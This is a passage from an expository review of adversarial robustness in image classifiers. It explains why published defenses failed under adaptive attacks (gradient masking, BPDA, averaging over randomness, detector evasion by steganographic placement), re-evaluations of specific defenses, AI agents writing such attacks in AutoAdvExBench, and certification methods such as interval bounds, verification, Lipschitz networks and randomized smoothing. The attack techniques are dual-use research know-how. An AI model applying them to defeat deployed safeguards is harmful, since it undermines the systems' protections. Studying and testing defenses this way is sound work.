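Another piece of their evidence is less convincing. They ranked the 1,000 ImageNet classes once by how easily an attack succeeds and once by how well the decoder recovers secrets, and report a cosine similarity of 0.74 between the rankings. Unless they first subtracted the average rank, this indicates no relationship, because two unrelated rankings of that length have a cosine similarity of about 0.75.

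Even if both tasks rely on high frequencies, a picture with only hidden data is not adversarial, according to Chen and colleagues. The data determines which color values go up or down, and this pattern has no particular relation to the classifier's gradient, so its effects on a class score mostly cancel out, like those of random noise. In the capacity calculation, the attack succeeds because it controls the direction of almost every change and leaves only the size to the data.

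To make one perturbation both store a secret and fool a classifier, Zhang and colleagues had to add a separate fooling term to the training loss. With a budget of 10/255, the resulting perturbations fooled five networks on 85.0–95.8% of pictures, and the secret could still be recovered. But the average error of the recovered secret rose to between 8.9 and 14.2 steps, so there seems to be a trade-off between the two goals within this small budget.

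Wang, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Perturbation-based Secret Key-Controlled Data Hiding*, stored between two and five pictures in one universal perturbation, each with its own key. At a budget of 8/255, they recovered two university badges with a PSNR of 37–40 dB. However, they trained the decoder on those same badges, so its weights may contain much of the information, which makes the result poor evidence of how much a perturbation can hold. They also didn't test whether the perturbation fools a classifier.

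Methods from steganography can also help an attacker by making the perturbation harder to detect. Bonnet and colleagues took a network designed to find hidden messages and trained it to recognize adversarial pictures. It detected 93.3% of pictures attacked with PGD, with false alarms on 5% of ordinary pictures. They then used a steganographic method to put the changes where they are hardest to detect. Detection fell to 20.7%, even though the average ℓ2 length of the perturbation had nearly tripled, and the attack still succeeded on about 88% of pictures. They had not retrained the detector on the new pictures, so a retrained detector might catch more of them.

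## Why have so many claimed defenses failed?

Bonnet and colleagues trained a detector that caught most adversarial pictures, but when they changed the attack, it missed most of them. Many other defenses have failed in much the same way. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later studies showed to be ineffective.

A defense can score well under attack either because few adversarial examples remain or because the attack can't find the ones that do. The people who design a defense usually also run the first attacks on it, and they can easily stop once the standard attacks fail. The later studies relied on adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defense using knowledge of how it works.

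### Gradient masking

A defense causes gradient masking if it makes the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. According to *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022), a truly robust network has a decision boundary farther from the image, while masking leaves the boundary as close as before and changes only the direction of the gradient.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, distinguish three forms. In the first, shattered gradients, the slopes are missing or wrong, often because the defense includes an operation such as rounding or JPEG compression. The earlier linear classifier has 3,072 weights of +0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can lower its score by 0.96. If a defender rounds every color value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classification, a tiny change to a value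 almost never affects the score, so the slopes are zero and PGD never leaves its starting point. But a change of 8 steps pushes about half of the values past a rounding threshold, and each of those moves by 16 steps. The average move is still 8 steps, so the original perturbation still lowers the score by about 0.96.

An evaluator can recover a useful gradient with a technique that Athalye and colleagues named backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The evaluator runs the image through the real defense on the forward pass, but computes the gradient as if the troublesome step were a smooth function that behaves similarly. If the step returns nearly the same image that it receives, the simplest substitute is a function that returns its input unchanged. In the rounding example, this gives exactly the gradient of the undefended classifier. With deep networks the gradient is only approximately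 right, so the attack needs more iterations.

One defense that this method broke was thermometer encoding, which replaces each color value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, for example, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its inventors combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against an attack with full access to the defense, at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). Perturbations transferred from another network lowered accuracy to 67%, which was a warning sign because an attack with full access should do at least as much damage. BPDA lowered accuracy to 30%, well below the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured for ordinary adversarial training. They attribute the difference to the weak attack used to train the thermometer-encoded model.

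### Randomness and long computations

The second form comes from defenses that make random choices each time they process a picture. The gradient then changes from one run to the next, and a step that helps against one set of choices may not help against another. Evaluators therefore average the gradient over many runs, the expectation over transformation that Stalder and colleagues also used. This works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients,

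∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))],

where t is the random transformation. Suppose the true average slope at one color value is 0.1, but individual runs vary around it with a standard deviation of 1. A single run gives the correct sign only 54% of the time, while an average of 100 runs gives it 84% of the time.

One ImageNet defense resized each picture to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels and placed it at a random position in a 331 by 331 frame, which allows about 12,500 combinations of size and position. The defense's inventors attacked it using a small fixed set of combinations, which reduced accuracy to 32.8%, and wrote that a much larger attack would be "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues drew new combinations at every step instead of trying them all, and accuracy fell to 0%. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier erred in all ten runs.

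The third form, vanishing and exploding gradients, occurs when a defense applies a network many times in a row. The slope of the whole chain is the product of the slopes of its steps, so it can become too small or too large to be much use for choosing a direction. Over 100 steps, for example, the product is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ if each step has a slope of 0.8 and about 80 million if each has a slope of 1.2.

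If a defense cleans pictures before classifying them, evaluators can sometimes avoid computing gradients through the cleaning step by searching only among pictures that it would leave unchanged. They can also replace the whole step with a stand-in when they compute gradients. PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to move each picture toward more probable ones, had a claimed accuracy of 46% on CIFAR-10 under attack. Athalye and colleagues lowered it to 9% with such a stand-in.

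Athalye and colleagues' result for Defense-GAN was less complete. This defense replaces a handwritten digit with the closest picture that a generator can produce. They found adversarial examples among the generator's own pictures, which a perfect version of the defense would leave unchanged. The real version's search for the closest picture is imprecise, so it altered the examples and the attack failed. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded on only 45% of digits.

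### When the loss itself is flat

A poor choice of loss can cause the same problem even in a network with no unusual steps. If the correct class's score is 20 higher than every other score, the softmax gives it a confidence within a few billionths of 1. In the single-precision arithmetic that most networks use, this rounds to exactly 1. The cross-entropy loss and its gradient are then both zero, so the attack has no gradient to follow. Computing the loss directly from the scores avoids this, for example by using the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score.

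*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) gives an example from networks that read marks on ballots. One network kept 16% accuracy under an attack that used the cross-entropy loss, even though the attack could set every pixel to any value. True robust accuracy at that budget is zero, so the remaining 16% is due to a failure of the attack.

Masking can also arise unexpectedly. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports strong masking in networks that are differentiable throughout and contain no step like JPEG compression.

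### The record since 2017

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial images. The next year, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a major machine learning conference. All nine were claimed, but not proven, to be robust against attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues' new attacks circumvented six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly.

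One of the seven papers tested transformations such as JPEG compression and rebuilding an image from patches of clean images, and reported over 60% accuracy on ImageNet for the best of them. Attacks that combined stand-ins with averaging lowered this to 0%. Another defense randomly switched off parts of the network, and its inventors had tested it with a single gradient step. Averaging ten gradients per step also lowered its accuracy to 0%.

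Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims for the other two defenses, both forms of adversarial training. In their test, the network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy, and RobustBench now lists 44.04% for it. Its accuracy fell by only about three points after six years of stronger attacks and a change of test, while most defenses from the same period lost nearly all of theirs.

Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defenses in 2020, and in 2022 Croce and colleagues broke nine that adapt to each image as they classify it. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) credits the 2020 paper with the observation that breaking a defense had become mainly a matter of applying known techniques thoroughly.

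These counts don't give a failure rate, because attackers chose which defenses to examine. They also had little reason to examine most of them, so a defense may be unbroken only because nobody has tried to break it. According to Carlini and colleagues, researchers generally don't consider breaking a single defense worth publishing, so attack papers tend to cover many at once.

### Three cases from the leaderboard

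AutoAttack was meant to prevent such errors by giving everyone the same strong test, but a fixed test can miss weaknesses in some defenses. RobustBench therefore also lists the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced.

K-winners-take-all, which keeps only the k largest outputs of a layer and sets the others to zero, has the largest relative drop. A small change to the picture can change which outputs are kept, making the network's scores jump. Accuracy was 18.50% under AutoAttack and fell to 7.40% when evaluators added one more run of a gradient attack and 30 runs of Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradients. RobustBench also cites an adaptive evaluation that reduced accuracy to 0.16% on a different network with the same defense.

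In each of the other two cases, researchers added a component to a network that adversarial training had already made robust. One component is a neural ODE block, which computes its output by solving a differential equation. The other, MeanSparse, replaces values inside the network that are close to their average with that average. The table compares each result with the network's accuracy without the added component.

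| Addition | Network without it | With it, under AutoAttack | With it, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse, on the leading network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on another network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |

Each addition seemed to improve robustness by one to five points, and in each case a better attack removed the whole gain. Evaluators attacked the neural ODE with perturbations transferred from the original network, and MeanSparse with BPDA. The final figures are slightly below those of the original networks, but the networks with additions were also tested against more attacks, so this doesn't show that the additions did harm.

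These drops are much smaller than those of 2018 because adversarial training provided most of the robustness. They are still as large as many published improvements, so a two-point gain under AutoAttack is not enough to show that a new component adds robustness.

### Purification by diffusion models

Diffusion purification cleans a picture before a classifier labels it, and the classifier needs no special training. The defense adds random noise, which should drown out the perturbation, and a diffusion model then removes the noise step by step. According to *NADD* (2026), which proposes a defense of this kind, the cleaning can take several hundred steps.

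*DiffAttack* (2023) attributes AutoAttack's failure against this design to vanishing or exploding gradients, a great deal of randomness, and high memory use. Memory is a problem because backpropagation normally stores the intermediate results of every step.

*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) reports that most early papers on diffusion purification used BPDA and treated it as the strongest available attack. BPDA is weak against this defense. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that blurring and JPEG compression barely change a clean image, so an attack that treats them as doing nothing still gets roughly correct gradients. A diffusion purifier changes even clean images considerably, so the same approximation gives the wrong gradients. As a result, BPDA, which had exposed many earlier defenses, made diffusion purifiers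 look more robust than they were.

Better tests compute the gradient through the whole chain. DiffPure, one of the early purifiers, did this with an adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation backward. *DiffAttack* divides the chain into segments to save memory. If an attacker stores every tenth picture of a 100-step chain and recomputes the ten steps in between when needed, memory has to hold only about 20 results at once instead of 100, but the chain has to be run forward a second time.

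Such attacks lowered the robustness reported for diffusion purification, according to *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026). Defenders have responded with new purifiers and stricter tests. *NADD*, for example, evaluates with PGD, averaging gradients over 20 runs per step, following the 2023 evaluation paper. But *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) still describes purifiers as particularly vulnerable when an attacker computes gradients accurately.

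Some robustness may remain, but its size is uncertain because each estimate depends on how much computation the evaluator used. *Keep It Real* (2025) warns, as Athalye and colleagues did in 2018, that gradients that are hard to compute are no substitute for real robustness. If an attack takes ten seconds on one defense and one second on another but succeeds equally often, the two defenses are equally robust.

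### The multi-resolution ensemble

One defense appeared to match the best adversarially trained networks without adversarial training. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255. Adding light adversarial training raised the reported figures to 78% and 51%, which would both still be records on RobustBench.

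The defense copies each picture at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, adds noise, small shifts and changes in contrast and color, and feeds the stack of copies to one network. It then takes predictions from many of the network's inner layers as well as the last. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had noticed that when an attack makes a network label a dog as a car, the inner layers still mostly indicate a dog.

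A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions so that no single layer can dominate. Suppose three layers give the scores in the table, and an attack has succeeded only against layer C.

| | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 2 | 0 |
| Layer B | 3 | 1 |
| Layer C | 0 | 20 |
| Average | 1.7 | 7 |
| CrossMax | 0 | −2 |

With a simple average, the car wins because of layer C alone. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all its scores, which gives (0, −2), (0, −2) and (−20, 0). It then subtracts the highest remaining score for each class, which is zero for both here. Finally it takes the middle value for each class, and the dog wins. (When it combines layers of one network, the defense uses a value near the top of the list, such as the third highest, instead of the middle one.)

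The same rule makes gradients less useful to the attacker. Apart from the subtractions, each class's final score comes from one layer at a time, so the gradient contains little information about the other layers. When the attacker changes that layer's score enough, the final score comes from another layer instead.

Zhang and colleagues first checked whether the original test could have found adversarial examples. They retrained the network's last layer so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, but the original attack found only 60% of these examples. They then built a stronger attack in stages, with the following results.

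| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy with averaging instead of CrossMax, then transferred | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over random runs | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more runs and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result of this and a second attack for each picture | 10.9% | 13.6% |

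The largest drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from computing the perturbation with CrossMax removed, then applying it to the full defense. If CrossMax had made the network robust, these perturbations should have failed.

The test used only 100 pictures per dataset, but the resulting sampling error of about three percentage points is far too small for the original claim to be true. However, Zhang and colleagues trained their networks with the public code, and those networks scored 61.8% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, not 72%. The larger and adversarially trained versions were not public, so the re-evaluation doesn't cover the 78% and 51% results.

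### A mistake in the attack

The first version of this re-evaluation wrongly reported accuracy near zero. Fort (2025) explains in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the attack ran for up to 20 rounds and measured each round's budget from the previous round's result. The perturbation therefore grew from 8/255 to 15.8/255 in the second round and 23.6/255 in the third, and could reach 160/255. The attackers acknowledged the error within days and published the corrected figures above.

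Fort also attacked a stronger version of the defense, which uses all 54 layers of a ResNet152, and enforced the budget correctly. He reported a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100, about half that of the leading adversarially trained network. This is again only an upper bound, and it comes from an attack by one of the defense's inventors.

He also argues that some of the successful attacks change what people see. He showed a lecture audience two attacked pictures and a short list of labels. Most people chose "road" for a house and "mountain" for the sea, as the network had. Two selected pictures can't show how common this is, but Bartoldson and colleagues found the same problem in about 7% of CIFAR-10 test pictures in their human study. Correcting for even several times that rate would leave the released version of the ensemble far below its original score.

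Fort and Lakshminarayanan had also offered recognizable perturbations as evidence of robustness. When their attacks started from a blank image and targeted a class, the resulting images resembled that class, as often happens with robust networks. Zhang and colleagues found that some of their own successful perturbations were recognizable too, so the defense failed despite having this property. They mention that an earlier defense, ME-Net, also had recognizable perturbations and low robustness.

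### Can AI agents test defenses?

If breaking a defense mostly requires known techniques and patience, a program might be able to do it. Carlini and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench to test this. An AI agent receives a defense's code, usually with the paper, and 1,000 images. It succeeds if it writes an attack that lowers the defense's accuracy to less than half of what it was without the attack.

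Another reason so few defenses get a second test is that their code is often hard to run. Carlini and colleagues selected 211 papers with public code, but could get the defenses from only 46 to run after a few hours' work on each. The usual obstacles were outdated software and missing instructions. The benchmark contains 51 implementations from those 46 papers, plus 24 simplified versions written as exercises for students.

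The best agent on the real defenses used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of 51, or about 21%. On the exercises, the best agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and broke 18 of 24. The paper divides the work into four stages, and the agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed each stage for the following number of real defenses.

| Stage | Defenses completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defense on a picture | 31 |
| Compute a gradient through it | 22 |
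| Make a working one-step attack | 13 |
| Make a working multi-step attack | 11 |

Twenty of the 40 failures came at the first stage, before gradients mattered. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the TensorFlow library. At the last stage, agents failed when following the gradient did not lead to adversarial examples, and they never worked out how to fix this. They therefore could not yet recognize and overcome gradient masking, which is the core of the human attackers' work.

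These results are from March 2025, and the models are now several generations old, so 21% is a poor guide to what current agents could do. Agents that succeed at breaking defenses would also be useful to defenders, because the attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, cheap enough for anyone to run before publishing a claim that a defense works.

### Are defenses becoming harder to evaluate?

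Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that research on attacks and defenses has moved to problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate. Very little of their argument concerns image classifiers, and all six case studies are about language models, including attempts to make them produce harmful text and to remove knowledge from them. In this research, measuring success requires judgments such as whether an answer is harmful. The attacker may also write almost anything, and gradients are much less helpful because text consists of separate symbols.

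For image classifiers, researchers can define the robustness problem exactly. The attacker tries to cause a wrong label while keeping the perturbation within a numerical limit, and accuracy measures the result. Even so, Rando and colleagues describe robustness to small perturbations as largely unsolved and say that many evaluations still lack rigor. They take the slow progress on this well-defined problem as a bad sign for newer problems that are harder to define.

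Diffusion purification suggests that evaluation can become harder for image classifiers too, though for a different reason. The question is as well defined as before, but answering it thoroughly now takes far more computation.

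## What can be proved about a classifier's robustness?

A score based on attacks can fall whenever someone finds a better attack, as it did for most of the defenses in the previous section. A certificate is a proof, so if it is correct, no later attack can overturn it.

Each certificate covers only one picture, one norm and one radius. A certificate for a photograph of a cat at radius 2/255 in ℓ∞, for example, doesn't cover other photographs or changes of 3/255. It also doesn't show that the label is correct, since a classifier that labels every picture "dog" would have a certificate of unlimited radius for each one. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, which counts only the certified pictures that the classifier labels correctly.

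A certificate can also be useful when nobody knows the correct label. Suppose a classifier receives a picture that someone may have altered by up to 2/255, and the received picture has a certificate at that radius. The original is within 2/255 of the received picture, so the classifier would have given the original the same label.

### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) takes the least computation of any way to look for a certificate. It computes the lowest and highest value that each neuron could take, layer by layer. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) gives the rule for a layer with weights W. The center of the interval is the layer's output for the unaltered picture, and its width is set by |W| · ε, where |W| is W without its minus signs.

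Suppose a picture has only two values, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.4, and the ℓ∞ budget is 0.1. The network has two neurons, a = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and b = max(0, x₁ − x₂), and classifies the picture as "cat" if the score a − b − 0.57 is positive. For the unaltered picture, the score is 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.57 = 0.23.

1. Under attack, x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5.
2. The sum x₁ + x₂ therefore lies between 0.7 and 1.1, and the difference x₁ − x₂ between −0.1 and 0.3.
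3. Replacing negative numbers with zero leaves a between 0.7 and 1.1, and b between 0 and 0.3.
4. The lowest score these intervals allow is 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.57 = −0.17.

Since −0.17 is negative, IBP gives no certificate. But no attack can reach this score, because a is 0.7 only when x₁ is 0.4, and b is 0.3 only when x₁ is 0.6. IBP treats the two neurons as independent although they share their inputs. The true minimum is 0.03, so the picture is robust.

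IBP takes only about twice as much computation as running the network normally, so it can process very large networks. But each layer multiplies the excess width of the intervals from the layer before, and in a deep network trained in the ordinary way, the final intervals are usually too wide to rule out any answer. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) notes that IBP fails on such networks but gives reasonable estimates for networks trained with it. In certified training, the program computes a worst-case loss from the bounds and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Surprisingly, training with these loose intervals has produced better results than training with more accurate bounds.

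More accurate methods bound each neuron by linear functions of the picture, which lets them account for neurons that share inputs. In the example, b never exceeds 0.75 · (x₁ − x₂ + 0.1) within the budget. Substituting this bound for b shows that the score is at least 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.645, which has a minimum of −0.02 within the budget. This is much closer to the true minimum, but it doesn't prove robustness because it is still negative.

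### Complete verification

A complete method always finds either a proof or a counterexample if it has enough time. The usual one, branch and bound, splits the problem into cases and computes bounds for each. In the example, it splits on whether x₁ is at least as large as x₂:

- If it is, b equals x₁ − x₂, and the score is 2x₂ − 0.57, which is at least 0.03.
- If it isn't, b is zero, and the score is x₁ + x₂ − 0.57, which is at least 0.13.

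The score is positive in both cases, so the picture has a certificate. If a case remained undecided, the method would split it again on another neuron. Thirty neurons that could each be on or off within the budget would give more than a billion combinations, but good bounds settle many of them at once.

The difficulty therefore depends more on the number of undecided neurons than on the number of weights. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark that makes verification harder by rewriting a network so that more neurons are undecided but its outputs stay the same. Another benchmark uses VGG-16, an ImageNet network with 138 million weights. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties in that benchmark, some of which allowed changes to only a few pixels. By contrast, a benchmark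 of vision transformers that classify CIFAR-10 pictures uses networks with only two or three layers and about 70,000 weights, which its designers kept small to make verification easier.

Verification can take a long time even for networks trained to be easy to verify. For another benchmark in the competition, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures for each of six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 reached the limit without an answer, using almost five weeks of computing time in total. The table shows the four CIFAR-10 networks.

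| ℓ∞ budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 2/255 | wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 8/255 | standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 8/255 | wider | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

These results don't establish which network is more robust at 2/255. The wider network seems less robust, but this could be due to the time limit. If all the undecided pictures were robust, the wider network's robust accuracy would be 74.61%, compared with 72.62% for the other network.

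Verification programs also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN. These counts include claimed counterexamples that failed a check, so not all of them are false proofs. Some test networks contain hidden counterexamples to expose false proofs. Rounding is another problem, because many verifiers model networks as using exact numbers, while real networks use rounded ones. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Such proofs would be especially useful for programs like Vibecheck, which finished second without a recorded error and was created in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

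### Lipschitz-bounded networks

One can design a network whose scores can't change quickly, instead of analyzing a finished network. A function has Lipschitz constant K if its output never changes by more than K times the size of the change in its input. If a two-class network decides by the sign of a score f(x), and f has Lipschitz constant K, no perturbation shorter than |f(x)|/K can change its answer. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that computing such a certificate takes only one pass through the network.

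The exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is hard to compute, but it is at most the product of the layers' constants. This bound is often far too loose. If ten layers can each stretch a perturbation by a factor of 1.5, the product is about 58, so a score of 0.5 certifies a radius of only 0.009. The true constant may be much smaller, because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most.

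Designers avoid this looseness with orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their inputs without changing their lengths. Each layer then has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the product across layers is also 1, and a score of 0.5 certifies a radius of 0.5. This restriction makes the networks harder to train, and earlier ones fitted even CIFAR-100 poorly.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) extended this approach to networks with up to two billion weights. They proved that a convolution filter applied to a single channel preserves all lengths only if it has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can only shift the channel or reverse its sign. They therefore replaced convolutions with shifts of some channels by one position in each direction, and used orthogonal matrices to mix the channels. They also reduced the computation needed to keep the matrices orthogonal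 during training, which had been a major obstacle to larger networks.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, however large, because it uses only the classifier's outputs. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) defines a smoothed classifier g from a base classifier f. For an image x, g returns the label that f gives most often when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to x.

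Suppose f labels a share p of the noisy copies "cat", with p above one half. Adding a perturbation δ to the picture shifts every noisy copy by δ. g's answer can change only if the share labeled "cat" falls to one half or less, so the proof bounds how far the share can fall.

Cohen and colleagues show that the worst case is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. Along the direction of δ, the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard normal distribution below z, and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of this function. The boundary must then be σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original picture for a share p of the copies to be on the "cat" side. After the cloud moves toward the boundary by ‖δ‖₂, the share is

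Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂ / σ ).

This is above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is smaller than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so R is about 0.64. No perturbation with an ℓ2 length below 0.64 can change the smoothed classifier's prediction.

The guarantee is much weaker in ℓ∞. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by ε produces a perturbation of ℓ2 length ε · √3,072, or about 55.4ε. An ℓ2 radius of 0.64 therefore covers all ℓ∞ perturbations only up to 0.64/55.4, or about 2.9/255. To cover 8/255 with the same noise, f would have to label about 99.975% of the noisy copies correctly. At ImageNet's usual resolution, a radius of 0.64 guarantees only about 0.4/255. Cohen and colleagues prove that no larger radius follows from p alone, so a better ℓ∞ guarantee requires more information about f.

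More noise increases the radius for a given p, but it makes the pictures harder to recognize, which lowers p. With σ = 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of about 127 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. Cohen and colleagues trained f on noisy pictures because an ordinary classifier does poorly on them.

### The cost and risk of sampling

Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They first classify 100 noisy copies to choose the most likely label, then classify 100,000 new copies and count how often that label appears. From this count they calculate a lower confidence bound on p, which they use in place of p in the formula for R. If 90,000 of the new copies get that label, the bound is about 0.897, and the certified radius is 0.63 rather than the 0.64 that p = 0.9 would give.

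Certification took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 picture and 110 seconds per ImageNet picture on one graphics card. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures takes over 1,500 GPU-hours. Studies therefore often use small samples. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet pictures, and *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) used 250, which gives a standard error of up to about three percentage points.

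The noisy copies could also, by chance, be unusually easy to classify. The bound on p would then be too high, and the certificate could be false. Cohen and colleagues limited this risk to 0.1% per picture. Hu and colleagues argue that even this risk makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical, and that reducing it takes many more samples. The second claim seems overstated. In the example with 90,000 of 100,000 copies, reducing the risk to one in a million would require no more samples and would shrink the radius by less than 1%.

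A more practical weakness is that the proof applies to the ideal smoothed classifier, while users run an approximation. To save time, they may classify only 100 noisy copies and have the program decline to answer if the result is too close. On ImageNet, with σ = 0.25, the program declined on 12% of ordinary pictures. An attacker who stays just within the certified radius may be able to push the share of correct labels close to one half, so that the program usually declines even though the ideal classifier is still guaranteed to be correct.

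### The best certified accuracies

Certified accuracies are comparable only if they are measured with the same norm and radius, but different methods are usually tested at different radii. The table shows some leading results for Lipschitz-bounded networks, with the 2019 smoothing results for comparison.

| Pictures | Method | ℓ2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
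| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 2026 | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 2026 | 72/255 | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 2026 | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt, 2026 | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt, 2026 | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing, 2019 | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing, 2019 | 1 | 57% | 37% |

At radius 1 on ImageNet, smoothing with a ResNet-50 had already reached 37% certified accuracy in 2019, well above the 22.4% of a LipNeXt with two billion weights. Hu and colleagues' LipNeXt networks can be certified faster and without any risk of error from sampling, in exchange for much lower accuracy.

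Smoothing has also improved since 2019. Newer versions use a diffusion model to remove the noise from each copy before it is classified, so an ordinary pretrained classifier can serve as f. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) finds that the diffusion model misestimates the noise, which makes the resulting images slightly unfamiliar to the classifier. Its method trains the classifier to withstand this, and the paper reports the best ℓ2 results so far on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) proposes a method that is 9 to 12 times faster than diffusion-based smoothing but reports lower accuracy than those methods on ImageNet.

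These ℓ2 results can't be compared directly with the attack-based leaderboards, which use an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and an ℓ∞ budget for ImageNet. Certified and attack-based results can be compared directly on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, where the best network in Kaulen's benchmark has a certified accuracy of 35.49% and the attack-based record is 73.71%. The certified record is somewhat higher than 35.49%. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports that SortNet, a specialized Lipschitz-bounded network, beats the paper's own method at this budget, and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes Lipschitz-based methods as clearly the best there.

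Verification left only 1.34% of the pictures undecided, so the true robust accuracy of Kaulen's network is at most 36.83%. Weak proofs are therefore not the main reason for the gap between 35.49% and 73.71%. The network is much less robust than the record holder appears to be, and its clean accuracy is only 57.19%. Training a network to be easy to verify seems to reduce accuracy a great deal. The record holder may be twice as robust as Kaulen's network, but nobody can yet prove it.

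### Certified defenses against patches

Patch perturbations are too large for ℓ2 or ℓ∞ certificates to be useful, so certified patch defenses assume a maximum patch size, and usually a single square patch. The attacker may place the patch anywhere in the image and fill it with any pattern.

PatchGuard uses small receptive fields to limit how much of the network a patch can affect. A neuron's receptive field is the part of the picture that can affect it. In most deep networks, the receptive fields of the last neurons cover much of the picture, so one patch can influence nearly all of those neurons. PatchGuard also masks suspicious features before combining the rest.

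Small receptive fields limit how much of a classifier's evidence a patch can change. If a network examines windows of 17 by 17 pixels, spaced 8 pixels apart, in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, there are 26 × 26 = 676 windows, and each votes for one class. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of the picture, overlaps at most 36 of them (6 × 6). At worst, it moves 36 votes from the correct class to the runner-up, cutting the lead by 72, so a lead of more than 72 votes certifies that no patch of this size can change the prediction. However, no window shows the whole object, which makes ordinary pictures harder to classify.

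PatchCleanser avoids this drawback by masking the picture itself, so it works with any classifier. It uses a set of masks chosen so that at least one completely covers the patch, wherever the patch is.

1. Classify the picture once with each mask. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
2. If they disagree, take each mask whose answer differs from the majority and add every possible second mask.
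3. If all the answers with one of these first masks agree with its original answer, return that answer.
4. Otherwise, return the majority answer from the first step.

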